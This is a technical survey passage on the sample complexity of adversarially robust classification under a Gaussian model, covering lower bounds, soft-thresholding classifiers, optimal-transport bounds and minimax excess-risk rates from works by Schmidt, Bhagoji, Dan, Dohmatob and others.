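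Replacing labelled examples with unlabelled ones is consistent with the lower bound, because the bound applies to the total number of examples. A learner can always discard labels, so n labelled and m unlabelled examples are no more useful than n + m labelled ones. Unlabelled examples can still save a lot of labelling when photographs are plentiful and annotators are scarce.

Deng and colleagues show that the unlabelled inputs can come from a somewhat different source. A constant number of labelled examples, together with about ε²√d·log d unlabelled ones, brings the robust error down to 1%. The main condition is that the class means in the new source differ from the original ones by less than a fixed fraction, at most a quarter, of the distance between the new means.

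### One perturbation for every classifier

The perturbation in the proof depends on the training examples and the label of the input under attack, but not on the input itself or the classifier. An attacker who has the training set can compute θ̂ once, subtract it from every positive input, and add it to every negative one. Any classifier built from the same training set will then be wrong half the time, on average over the posterior for θ.

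We can check this directly for the mean classifier. In the case with one training example, the attack lowers the score by ⟨z̄, θ̂⟩ = ‖z̄‖₂²/2,501. Since ‖z̄‖₂² is about 2,501d, the drop is about d, which equals the average score. The attack moves each coordinate by at most about 0.12, less than half the budget.

Schmidt and colleagues connect this to transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one neural network to fool others. The comparison is limited because the perturbation here transfers only between algorithms that share a training set. If the attacker computed θ̂ from a different example, the average score would fall by only about 0.04%, because with so few examples θ̂ is almost entirely noise, and the noise in one training set is unrelated to the noise in another.

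Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested a similar perturbation on handwritten 3s and 7s. They shifted every image towards the other class by a Euclidean distance of 4, along the difference between the two class means. When a training set has equal numbers from each class, z̄ is half the difference between the class averages, so θ̂ points in the same direction. The shift left a faint trace of the other digit in some images, but a person could still easily identify the correct digit.

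| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

One perturbation per class thus seriously reduced the accuracy of four kinds of model, though it affected the convolutional network least. The mechanism probably differs from the one in the proof. With thousands of images of each digit, the class averages are mostly signal, so the shift removes real differences between the digits. In the Gaussian example, the shift is mostly noise that the classifiers have fitted as if it were signal.

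Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which attacks do not transfer. They altered two central pixels so that the pair had opposite signs in every image of a 3 and equal signs in every image of a 7. A quadratic model relies on this pattern, which a linear model can't use. Both models remained easy to fool, but the attack on each had no effect on the other, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations. In the Gaussian proof, attacks must transfer because the perturbation cancels all the information in the training data about the difference between the classes, whereas attacks on real models usually cancel only the information that one model uses.

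Transfer also has a theoretical explanation that does not involve training data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, study data produced by a generative model and show that two classifiers with very low error must share adversarial perturbations. Schmidt and colleagues object that these limits apply to human vision too, although people easily recognise most images that fool machines. The limits would also remain with infinitely many training examples, whereas the Gaussian lower bound disappears as n grows.

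### A shift of the class means

Because the perturbation is the same for every input of a class, it has the same effect as moving the class means before the test examples are drawn. Dan and colleagues state more generally that any classifier's robust error at θ is at least its standard error at any θ′ that differs from θ by at most ε in each coordinate. This holds because an adversary can always add θ′ − θ to positive inputs and subtract it from negative ones.

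Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower bound therefore also covers a change in the data between training and testing. The training examples come from clouds centred at ±θ, and the test examples from clouds centred at ±(θ − θ̂). If θ̂ is within the budget, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on the unperturbed test examples.

The shift can be tiny compared with the distance between the classes. With one training example in 100 million dimensions, the shift moves each class mean by about 200, while each mean lies about 10,000 from the origin. The classes stay almost exactly as far apart, and someone who knew the new means would make practically no errors. But the mean classifier's error rises from 0.003% to about 50%, because the shift cancels the small part of θ that it had learned.

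### Why margin bounds miss the gap

Long before this work, learning theory had bounds that relate the number of examples to the margin, the distance between the data and the boundary of a linear classifier. Robustness also depends on distance from the boundary, which raises the question of whether these bounds already imply the result.

The standard bound concerns the hard-margin support vector machine, which chooses the linear boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. If the inputs have length at most ρ and margin γ, its error is at most of order

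√( (ρ/γ)²/n ).

Some versions omit the outer square root. Either way, the bound becomes informative only when n exceeds about (ρ/γ)².

In the Gaussian model, ρ is about σ√d. The distance from an input to the best boundary is √d on average, so half the inputs have a margin below √d. Taking γ = √d makes (ρ/γ)² about σ², which is √d when σ = d^(1/4). (Schmidt and colleagues give d^(1/4), which is the value of ρ/γ before squaring.) The bound therefore gives about √d examples for standard accuracy alone, although one example is enough.

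With d = 100 million and σ = 50, inputs have length about 500,000 and a typical margin of 10,000, so the bound says nothing until n passes 2,500. An attack with ε = 1/4 reduces the margin to about 8,000 and hardly changes the length of the inputs. Applying the same formula to the attacked data raises the threshold to about 3,900. Going by margins alone, robustness would seem to cost about 56% more data. (The Gaussian classes overlap slightly, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but this barely affects the comparison.)

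Margin theory gives a bound of order √d examples for both standard and robust learning. This is the right order for robust learning with a constant ε but far too high for standard learning, so the bounds do not show the gap between the two. A tighter margin bound would not prove that every algorithm needs more examples to be robust, because it would still only put an upper limit on the error of one algorithm.

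Bounds based on VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a family of classifiers can produce, have a similar limitation. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, note that for linear classifiers this dimension is d + 1 with or without an adversary, so the resulting worst-case guarantees are the same for standard and robust classification.

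Their own paper does find a gap between standard and robust error for data with a margin. It considers classes that a linear classifier can separate robustly, but for which any larger attack budget would make perfect robustness impossible. For every algorithm and every n, some distribution of this kind gives an expected robust error of at least a constant times d/n. The support vector machine has standard error of order 1/n on the same distribution. Perfect robustness requires one exact boundary, and finding it takes many examples close to the edge of each class, whereas any boundary between the classes gives perfect standard accuracy.

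If the classes are still separated by a large margin after the attack, the factor d disappears from the error bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse an algorithm that goes through the training examples one by one, perturbs each to fool the current classifier, and corrects the weights whenever the attack succeeds. Its robust error is at most of order (Δ/γ)²/n, where Δ is the diameter of the attacked data and γ is the margin left after the attack. The two Gaussian classes have a large margin, yet robust learning still becomes harder as d grows. This is consistent with the bound, which grows like √d in the Gaussian model because Δ/γ grows like d^(1/4).

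## The smallest robust error attainable at each sample size

The 2018 lower bound leaves a wide range of sample sizes unresolved. In the example with 100 million dimensions, it rules out robust learning from four examples, while the mean classifier needs more than 100. Bhagoji and colleagues replaced the bound with a formula for the smallest expected robust error that any learning algorithm can reach at each sample size n, under the same Gaussian prior. They first solved the problem for a known θ. The solution carries over to an unknown θ because, given the training data, the two classes are again Gaussian, centred at plus and minus the posterior mean.

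### The best robust classifier when θ is known

Standard error is easy to minimize by choosing the most probable label at each point. Robust error can't be minimized point by point, because the label at one point also affects robustness at every point an adversary could move there. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three Gaussian classes on a line, holding 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The most accurate classifier assigns an interval to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error.

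For two Gaussian classes of the same shape, the kind of attack used in the 2018 proof is enough to determine the smallest possible robust error. The adversary subtracts a fixed vector z, whose coordinates are all at most ε in absolute value, from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Dan and colleagues showed that, for any such z, no classifier's robust error can be lower than Q(‖θ − z‖₂/σ), the smallest standard error for classes centred at ±(θ − z). The strongest bound comes from the z that makes θ − z as short as possible.

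The adversary can minimize this length one coordinate at a time. If |θᵢ| is at most ε, it sets zᵢ = θᵢ and erases the coordinate. If |θᵢ| is larger, it moves the coordinate towards zero by ε. What remains of θ is the vector T_ε(θ) with coordinates

T_ε(θ)ᵢ = sign(θᵢ) · max(|θᵢ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. No classifier can have a robust error below Q(‖T_ε(θ)‖₂/σ).

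A linear classifier reaches this limit. Take w = T_ε(θ) as the weight vector. Each nonzero weight has the same sign as θᵢ and size |θᵢ| − ε, so the average score left after the worst attack is

⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ = Σ |wᵢ|(|θᵢ| − ε) = ‖w‖₂².

The formula for the robust error of a linear classifier then gives Q(‖w‖₂²/(σ‖w‖₂)), which equals the lower bound. Hence

robust Bayes error = Q(‖T_ε(θ)‖₂/σ).

Nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, cannot improve on this, and the adversary gains nothing against the optimal classifier by tailoring its perturbation to each input. Bhagoji and colleagues prove a similar result for any covariance shared by the two classes and any attack set that is convex and symmetric about the origin. Outside special cases such as the one above, one must solve a convex optimization problem instead of soft-thresholding.

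Soft-thresholding can greatly change the classifier. Suppose 100 of 10,000 coordinates of θ equal 1 and the rest equal 0.2, with σ = 5 and ε = 1/4. The small coordinates make up 80% of the squared length of θ, so an ordinary classifier relies on them heavily, but the adversary can erase them all.

| | w = θ | w = T_ε(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates used | 10,000 | 100 |
| Standard error | 0.0004% | 2.3% |
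| Robust error | 59% | 6.7% |

No classifier here minimizes both the standard and the robust error. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this conflict to a mismatch between the noise, which is the same in every direction, and the ℓ∞ ball, which has corners. If the adversary's budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the best shift is along θ. It shortens θ without changing its direction, so the classifier with w = θ is optimal for every budget, and the robust Bayes error is Q((‖θ‖₂ − ε)/σ) as long as ε is less than ‖θ‖₂.

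That agreement also depends on the classes being equally common. Dobriban and colleagues solve the Euclidean case for unequal classes with a different proof, which uses the fact that, among sets with the same Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when enlarged. Suppose 20% of inputs are positive, θ has length 1 and σ = 1. The most accurate classifier answers +1 when ⟨θ, x⟩ exceeds 0.69. Against Euclidean perturbations of up to 0.5, the best cut-off rises to 1.39, so the classifier assigns fewer inputs to the rarer class. For ℓ∞ attacks, they find that soft-thresholding θ still gives the best linear classifier when the classes are unequal.

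The example in the table also shows a weakness of the mean classifier. As n grows, its weights converge to θ, not to T_ε(θ), so its robust error settles at 59% however much data it receives. Dan and colleagues point out that its excess risk does not generally vanish for this reason. (The guarantee for the mean classifier in the earlier section does not cover this case, since θ has length 22 here instead of √d = 100.)

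### Pairs of examples that no classifier can get right

Bhagoji and colleagues derive the Gaussian result from a theorem that holds for any two classes. If the perturbation sets of a positive and a negative example overlap, the adversary can turn both examples into the same input. The classifier gives that input only one label, so it is wrong on at least one of the two. For ℓ∞ attacks, the sets overlap when the two examples differ by at most 2ε in every coordinate.

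One such pair forces only a small error, but combining many pairs gives a larger lower bound. Suppose each class consists of ten equally likely inputs, and we can match three positive inputs with three different negative ones so that each matched pair overlaps. Every classifier then fails on at least three of the 20 inputs, so its robust error is at least 15%.

The best bound of this kind comes from the matching with the most overlapping pairs. For continuous distributions, finding it is an optimal transport problem, in which one moves the probability mass of one class onto the other as cheaply as possible. Here moving a positive example onto a negative one costs nothing if their perturbation sets overlap and 1 if they do not. Write C for the smallest possible average cost. Then, for equally common classes,

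smallest robust error of any classifier = (1 − C)/2.

In the small example, seven of ten pairs do not overlap, so C = 0.7 and the formula gives 15%. The harder half of the theorem is that some classifier always achieves this value. For finitely many inputs, this half is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about matchings between two sets.

In the Gaussian case, the fixed shift gives the matching. It moves a positive input x to x − z and a negative input x′ to x′ + z, and we pair x with x′ when they land on the same point. The shifted distributions share a fraction 2Q(‖θ − z‖₂/σ) of their mass, and half of that fraction is the error bound found above.

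Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that most earlier theories derive adversarial examples from the mistakes a classifier already makes on unaltered data. The transport bound can be positive even when some classifier makes no such mistakes. Dohmatob extends the bound to a more general description of attacks. There, the best classifier's error may be higher than the bound, but the two are equal when the attack is limited by distance and every two points have a midpoint, as in ordinary space.

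When the classes have different variances, no shift can make them coincide, so a single shift per class is not always the best attack. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) solves the one-dimensional case for arbitrary means and variances. For two Gaussians with the same mean but different variances, the optimal transport plan divides the line into regions and uses five maps.

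### The exact minimum when θ is unknown

Now let the coordinates of θ be independent standard Gaussians, as in the 2018 theorem, and let θ̂ be the posterior mean after n examples. Under the predictive distribution from the 2018 proof, which has centre yθ̂ and variance σ²(1 + 1/(σ² + n)) in each coordinate, the problem becomes the one with a known mean, with θ̂ in place of θ. The learner's best choice is therefore the weight vector T_ε(θ̂), which is computed by averaging the products yx, multiplying the average by n/(σ² + n), and soft-thresholding the result at ε.

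Averaging the robust Bayes error of this problem over all training sets gives the smallest expected robust error that any algorithm can achieve. Bhagoji and colleagues state the result with noise of variance 1, a prior of variance 1/m on each coordinate and a budget β. Let v be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, let t be one more such number, and set ρ² = m(m + n)/n. Their minimum is the probability that t is at least zero and that v is the sum of two vectors, one of Euclidean length at most ρt and the other with no coordinate larger than βρ in absolute value. (The paper's definition omits the condition on t, without which the probability would double.)

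To translate this, put m = σ² and β = ε/σ, and write

u = 1 + σ²/n and λ = ε√u.

Then ρ = σ√u and βρ = λ. Subtracting up to λ from each coordinate of v leaves T_λ(v), so the condition on v becomes ‖T_λ(v)‖₂ ≤ σ√u · t. Taking the probability over t first gives

minimum expected robust error = E[ Q( ‖T_λ(v)‖₂ / (σ√u) ) ].

The proof in the paper's appendix needs a small correction, because its variance for a new input includes only the noise and omits the uncertainty about θ that remains after training. The exact formula has σ√(1 + 1/(σ² + n)) in place of σ, which changes the denominator by at most 0.02% when σ = 50.

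In high dimension, the formula simplifies further. The squared length of T_λ(v) is a sum of d independent terms, so it is usually close to d times their mean. Let g be one standard normal number and define s(λ)² as the mean of max(|g| − λ, 0)². Then

minimum robust error ≈ Q( √d · s(λ) / (σ√u) ).

The coordinates of θ̂ have typical size 1/√u, so λ is the attack budget measured in units of that size, and s(λ) measures how much of the estimate survives the attack. Without an adversary, λ = 0 and s(λ) = 1, and the formula gives the smallest standard error. An integral gives

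s(λ)² = 2(1 + λ²)Q(λ) − 2λφ(λ),

where φ is the standard normal density.

The bound of Schmidt and colleagues is the same expression with the noise in the test input left out. In the present notation, it is half the probability that no coordinate of v exceeds λ. It therefore treats any signal that survives the attack as enough to classify perfectly, whereas the exact formula compares the length of what survives with the noise. (The caption of a diagram in Bhagoji and colleagues' paper attaches the 2018 bound to the case without an adversary and vice versa, but the main text has them the right way round.)

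The difference is large in the example with d = 100 million, σ = 50 and ε = 1/4. The table gives robust errors. An entry of 0% means the error is below 0.001%.

| Examples | 2018 lower bound | Exact minimum | Mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 37 | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| 117 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With six examples, the 2018 bound no longer rules out a robust classifier, but even the best possible learner does no better than random guessing. That learner needs 37 examples to reach a robust error of 1%, about a third as many as the mean classifier needs. The exact formula is also informative in lower dimensions, such as d = 10,000 with σ = 10 and ε = 1/4. There, the 2018 bound could not rule out robust learning from one example, but the formula gives a minimum robust error of about 48%.

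### Where the logarithm belongs

Schmidt and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed lies between a constant times ε²√d/log d and a constant times ε²√d. Bhagoji and colleagues write that their formula, which accounts for the test noise, closes this gap, but they do not work out which bound is tight. A calculation from the formula shows that the lower bound is tight, so the log d factor remains.

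Fix ε and let σ² = c√d for a constant c. When n is much smaller than σ², u is close to σ²/n, and λ² is close to ε²σ²/n. The square of the number inside Q is then about

d · s(λ)² · n/σ⁴ = n · s(λ)²/c².

For large λ, s(λ)² is roughly 4φ(λ)/λ³, which falls like exp(−λ²/2) apart from powers of λ. The sample size n is itself c√d · ε²/λ². Up to constants and powers of λ, the square of the number inside Q is therefore

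√d · exp(−λ²/2).

This is close to zero when λ² is well above log d and very large when λ² is well below it. The change happens at λ² ≈ log d, and substituting λ² = ε²σ²/n gives

n ≈ ε²σ²/log d = cε²√d/log d.

As d grows, the smallest attainable robust error approaches 1/2 if the learner has fewer examples than this number by any fixed factor, and zero if it has more by any fixed factor. The 2018 bound was closer to the true number of examples than its constants suggested. In its sharpest form, it stops working when the largest coordinate of v reaches λ, at λ² ≈ 2 log d, which corresponds to half the true number.

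The rest of the gap arises because the mean classifier needs more examples than the optimal learner, by a factor that grows like log d. By the earlier analysis of its weights, the mean classifier needs more than roughly 0.64ε²σ² examples, which is of order ε²√d with no logarithm in the denominator.

Convergence to these limits is slow because the calculation ignores powers of λ. At 100 million dimensions, ε²σ²/log d is only about 8, but the formula itself gives an error of 30% at 20 examples and 1% at 37. The limiting expressions also suggest that the mean classifier needs about 12 times as many examples as the optimal learner, but the actual ratio at an error of 1% is about 3.

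The optimal learner needs fewer examples because it ignores most of the coordinates. A unit of weight on coordinate i adds |θ̂ᵢ| to the expected score if it has the right sign, and the adversary can subtract ε. Weight on a coordinate whose estimate is smaller than ε in absolute value therefore lowers the expected score under attack. With 37 examples, about 96% of coordinates have estimates this small. The mean classifier gives weight to all of them, and their combined effect makes it misclassify nearly every attacked input.

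The remaining 4% are nearly four million coordinates, and each provides weak evidence. The estimate has the same sign as θᵢ in about 62% of them, compared with 54% of all coordinates. Together they are enough to classify robustly, because the expected contribution of each exceeds what the adversary can remove.

The learner's cut-off for the plain average of the products yx is εu, or about 17 in this example, although a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. With so few examples, an average that large is mostly noise, but it is still better evidence about the sign of θᵢ than a small one. The method does not rely on unusually large coordinates in θ. If every coordinate were +1 or −1, a learner could still select the coordinates with the largest averages and would again need only on the order of ε²√d/log d examples.

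The optimal learner achieves this saving only if it is given ε, σ and the prior, which it needs to set its cut-off, whereas the mean classifier uses only the examples. The formula gives the optimal learner's error averaged over θ, so it does not guarantee that error for every θ.

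## Signal-to-noise ratio under attack and the minimax rate

Dan and colleagues asked what a learner can guarantee for every θ when it knows neither the prior nor the covariance of the noise. On some distributions, every classifier has high robust error, even with unlimited training data. They therefore measured the excess risk, which is a classifier's robust error minus the robust Bayes error. The minimax rate is how fast the worst-case excess risk of the best algorithm falls as n grows. They found that this risk scales as d/n times a factor that shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart.

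### Two signal-to-noise ratios

Let the noise have any covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The usual measure of how far apart the classes are is the distance between θ and −θ, with each direction measured in units of the noise in that direction:

StdSNR = 2√(θᵀΣ⁻¹θ).

The smallest possible standard error is Q(StdSNR/2). When Σ = σ²I, StdSNR is just 2‖θ‖₂/σ.

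AdvSNR is the distance that remains after the adversary has moved the means towards each other by the best fixed shift δ:

AdvSNR = 2 · min √((θ − δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − δ)), over all δ within the budget.

The budget can be ε times any closed convex set that is symmetric about the origin, such as a cube or a ball. The robust Bayes error is Q(AdvSNR/2). For ℓ∞ attacks and Σ = σ²I, the soft-thresholding from the previous section gives the best shift, and AdvSNR is 2‖T_ε(θ)‖₂/σ.

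Correlated noise changes the adversary's best shift. Suppose two coordinates each have noise of variance 1, with correlation 0.8, and let θ = (1, 0) and ε = 0.5. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but an ordinary classifier can use it to cancel some of the noise in the first. With weights (1, −0.8), its standard error is 4.8%. Soft-thresholding would move the means to ±(0.5, 0) and lower the ratio from 3.33 to 1.67. Moving the second coordinate as well puts the means at ±(0.5, 0.4) and lowers the ratio to 1. The best robust classifier then ignores the second coordinate and has a robust error of 31%, compared with 43% for the ordinary classifier.

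StdSNR alone is a poor guide to robustness, as an example from Dan and colleagues shows. The noise is the identity matrix, the ℓ∞ budget is 6/√d, and two possible means both have length 6:

- θ₁ has every coordinate equal to 6/√d.
- θ₂ has a first coordinate of 6 and zeros elsewhere.

θ₁ and θ₂ both have a StdSNR of 12 and a smallest possible standard error of Q(6), about 10⁻⁹ (the paper prints 10⁻⁸). The adversary can erase every coordinate of θ₁, so θ₁ has an AdvSNR of 0 and no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. For θ₂, the adversary can only shorten the one large coordinate, and the robust Bayes error is Q(6 − 6/√d). With d = 10,000, the adversary's budget is 0.06 and this error is still only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

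Between these extremes, suppose the signal is spread evenly over k of the d coordinates. The signal length remaining after the attack is then 6 − 6√(k/d). If a quarter of the coordinates carry the signal, the remaining length is 3, and the best possible robust error is Q(3), or 0.13%.

### A classifier that estimates what it needs

If θ and Σ were known, the best robust classifier would have weights Σ⁻¹(θ − δ), with δ the adversary's best shift. Dan and colleagues replace the unknown quantities with estimates from the training data:

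1. Average the products yx to get z̄, and compute the sample covariance Σ̂, which is the average of xxᵀ minus z̄z̄ᵀ.
2. Find the δ̂ within the budget that minimizes (z̄ − δ)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(z̄ − δ).
3. Use the weight vector ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(z̄ − δ̂).

Step 2 is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves efficiently. The learner needs the attack set and ε as inputs, but not the AdvSNR.

If the learner also knows that the noise is σ²I and the attack is ℓ∞, the procedure reduces to soft-thresholding z̄ at ε. The Bayesian learner of the previous section soft-thresholds the same average at ε(1 + σ²/n). The two cut-offs nearly agree when n is well above σ², but they can differ greatly when n is smaller. With σ = 50, ε = 1/4 and n = 37, the cut-offs are 0.25 and about 17.

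For a distribution with AdvSNR r, the excess risk of the plug-in classifier is at most a constant times

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n,

with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The theorem requires r to stay above some positive constant. When r is close to zero, the constant classifier is already nearly optimal.

The factor d/n comes from the squared error of the estimates. For the best classifier, the number inside Q is r/2. For the learned one it is r/2 − s, where s is a shortfall. The slope of Q at r/2 has size e^(−r²/8)/√(2π), so a small shortfall adds about e^(−r²/8)·s/√(2π) to the error. Because the best weights maximize the number inside Q, a small error in the weights lowers it only to second order. When the covariance is known, the paper's algebra gives the inequality

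s ≤ (z̄ − θ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z̄ − θ) / (2√(ŵᵀΣŵ)).

The numerator is the squared estimation error in units of the noise, which averages exactly d/n. The denominator approaches r, so s is at most about d/(rn).

For example, with d = 50, an AdvSNR of 4 and n = 5,000 examples, the robust Bayes error is 2.3%, and by this calculation the excess is at most about 0.013 percentage points, a bound that halves when n doubles.

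If the learner must also estimate the covariance, the error in Σ̂ adds a term that grows with r² to the numerator. This is why the general bound has a factor of r where the bound for known covariance has 1/r.

### Where the mean classifier stops improving

The mean classifier's excess risk generally does not vanish as the sample grows. Dan and colleagues compared it with the plug-in classifier in a simulation in 50 dimensions, with identity covariance and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. One coordinate of θ exceeds the budget by 0.5, 1 or 2, and the other 49 equal it, so the adversary can erase all but one coordinate. They trained both classifiers on between 50 and 12,800 examples, ten times at each size. The plug-in classifier's excess risk kept falling, while the mean classifier's levelled off above zero.

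The exact formula for linear classifiers gives the levels at which the mean classifier must settle.

| AdvSNR | Robust Bayes error | Mean classifier with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.9% |

Each of the 49 small coordinates adds exactly as much to the score as the adversary can remove, so under attack they contribute noise but no signal.

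*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives a condition for avoiding this conflict. For uncorrelated noise and ℓ∞ attacks too small to erase θ entirely, one classifier minimizes both standard and robust error only if all nonzero coordinates of θ have the same absolute value. The mean classifier is therefore consistent when every coordinate is ±1 and the noise is the same in each, but generally not when the coordinates are draws from a Gaussian. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice, but they also show that for a small attack budget ε, switching to the best robust classifier raises the standard error by at most a constant times ε².

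The mean classifier still suffices for the √d theorem despite this limitation. The theorem only requires a robust error of 1%, which the classifier can reach even with a small excess error that never disappears.

### A lower bound without a prior

Dan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve much on the plug-in classifier in the worst case. Among all distributions with AdvSNR r, the worst-case excess risk of any algorithm is at least of order

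e^(−(1/8 + o(1))r²) · d/n,

where o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as r grows. Their proof turns the robust problem into an ordinary one, for which Li and colleagues had established the rate in 2017.

Let θ′ = θ − δ be the mean after the adversary's best shift. Any classifier's robust error at θ is at least its standard error at θ′, as an earlier section explained. The smallest possible value of each error is Q(r/2). Subtracting this minimum from both errors shows that a classifier's excess robust risk at θ is at least its excess standard risk at θ′.

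The argument covers the worst case only if every θ′ with StdSNR r comes from some θ with AdvSNR r. For ℓ∞ attacks and noise σ²I, moving each coordinate of θ′ away from zero by ε gives such a θ. With ε = 0.25, for example, θ′ = (0.5, −0.3) comes from θ = (0.75, −0.55), and soft-thresholding θ recovers θ′. For other attack sets and covariances, the proof adds to θ′ the allowed δ that maximizes θ′ᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The argument uses no prior on θ, so it avoids the main restriction of the earlier lower bounds.

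The proof skips a step. The comparison holds for any fixed classifier, but a learned classifier depends on its training data, which come from θ in the robust problem and from θ′ in the ordinary one. Data from θ could be more informative. For ℓ∞ attacks and noise σ²I, restricting θ′ to positive coordinates fills the gap. Then θ is θ′ plus ε in every coordinate, and a learner can convert data from θ into data from θ′ by subtracting yε from each coordinate. Once n is well above d, the ordinary problem is still as hard within this smaller family.

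A Euclidean adversary shortens θ without turning it, so θ is longer than θ′ and its direction is easier to learn. If the noise is known to be σ²I, the mean classifier's excess risk at θ is about r/(r + 2ε/σ) times the ordinary excess risk at θ′. The theorem still holds because its worst case is taken over all covariances, including those with noise so large that the attack hardly matters, but it does not give the right rate for every fixed noise level.

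The upper and lower bounds also depend differently on r. The bound from Li and colleagues has a factor of 1/r where the plug-in bound has r, so the two differ by a factor of r², or 36 at AdvSNR 6. When the covariance is known, the plug-in bound also has the factor 1/r, and this gap closes.

### How much slower the robust rate is

Both the standard and the robust rate contain d/n, so their ratio depends only on the exponential factors, apart from powers of r:

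log(robust rate / standard rate) ≈ (StdSNR² − AdvSNR²)/8.

This difference has the wrong sign in the paper's main text, which would imply that robust learning is faster, but the formula in the appendix is correct. For Euclidean attacks with identity covariance, the right-hand side equals ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2.

Dan and colleagues distinguish three cases for Euclidean attacks. If ε is at most of order 1/‖θ‖₂, the robust rate is slower by at most a constant factor. If ε is at least of order log d/‖θ‖₂ and ‖θ‖₂ at least of order log d, the factor can grow like a power of d. If ε is at least of order d/‖θ‖₂ and ‖θ‖₂ at least of order √d, the factor can be exponential in d. The table gives one example of each, for d = 100 and ‖θ‖₂ = 10.

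| Budget ε | Product ε‖θ‖₂ | Robust rate slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.46 | log d | 90 |
| 5 | d/2 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The last factor is very large but has little practical effect. With 1,000 examples, the formula e^(−r²/8)·d/n gives an excess standard risk of about 2 × 10⁻²³ and an excess robust risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Both are negligible if an error of 1% is acceptable. The ratio between them is so large mainly because the standard problem is very easy.

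### Why the rate does not sharpen the √d theorem

The 2018 theorem of Schmidt and colleagues bounds the average error under a prior, and it concerns how many examples a learner needs before its robust error falls clearly below 1/2. The d/n rate is not a stronger version of this result. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, mistakenly credits Schmidt and colleagues with a minimax lower bound of d/n on excess risk. *Robust Alignment* presents √d/log d as a growing gap between standard and robust error, but the factor compares numbers of examples, and a gap between errors can never exceed 1.

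The d/n rate and the earlier upper bound of a constant times √d examples can both hold, even though a rate of d/n would suggest that robust learning needs about d examples. For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 1/4, with every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1. The AdvSNR is then 15, and the robust Bayes error is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table gives typical results for a learner that knows the covariance and soft-thresholds z̄ at ε.

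| Examples | Robust error | Multiple of the robust Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 14% | 4 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁷ |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 71 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.65 |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.05 |

The √d theorem covers the first three rows, where the classifier goes from useless to nearly perfect. The d/n rate describes the last row and beyond. In that range, the excess is about d/(2n) times the robust Bayes error, or 5% of it at 100,000 examples.

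The rate holds only for such large n because Q falls very steeply when r is large. Once n is well above d/r², the shortfall s is a small fraction of r/2 and the robust error is tiny. In the setting of the √d theorem, r grows like d^(1/4), so d/r² grows like √d. But the excess risk is proportional to s only when rs is small. Since s is about d/(rn), this requires n to be well above d, whatever the value of r. If the learner has to estimate the covariance, the plug-in method also needs n to exceed d, because otherwise the sample covariance is singular and step 2 is undefined.

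The minimax lower bound is weak at small n. With one example in the table's setting, the expression e^(−r²/8)·(1/r)·d/n is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A robust error of 1% is impossible with one example under the Gaussian prior, but the minimax bound would not rule it out even if the unknown constant were 1 and the bound held at such a small n. The bounds of Schmidt and colleagues and of Bhagoji and colleagues are much more informative when n is small.

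Another √d result concerns excess risk. Kumano considers means at distance of order √d from the origin, with noise of constant size and an attack that removes all but a constant part of that distance. A linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind language models, needs only one example to come within a fixed δ of the best standard error when d is large. To come within δ of the best robust error, it needs a number of examples proportional to √d.

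Robust learning needs fewer than order d examples in this case, even though the AdvSNR stays bounded. As with the Euclidean attacks above, the true means are much farther apart than the attacked ones, so their direction is easier to learn. The worst case of Dan and colleagues, however, includes distributions whose means are close together relative to the noise even before the attack. If StdSNR stays constant as d grows, ordinary learning also needs on the order of d examples, and the gap between one example and √d disappears.

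### Later minimax results

Later work has mostly relaxed the Gaussian assumption. Dohmatob studies linear classifiers for almost arbitrary data, requiring only that no linear score concentrates its probability at a single value. The excess error over the best robust linear classifier is at most of order √(d·log n/n), for every attack strength at once. This rate is optimal up to the logarithmic factor, because ordinary classification without further assumptions already has a minimax rate of √(d/n).

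Without the Gaussian model, the general rate applies, and reducing the excess tenfold requires about 100 times as many examples, compared with 10 times as many at the Gaussian rate. Computation also becomes harder because, for robust linear classification in general, no convex loss function leads reliably to the best classifier. Dohmatob therefore minimizes a smoothed count of the robust errors, which is not convex. The theory assumes that this minimization succeeds, as it did in experiments in 20 dimensions.

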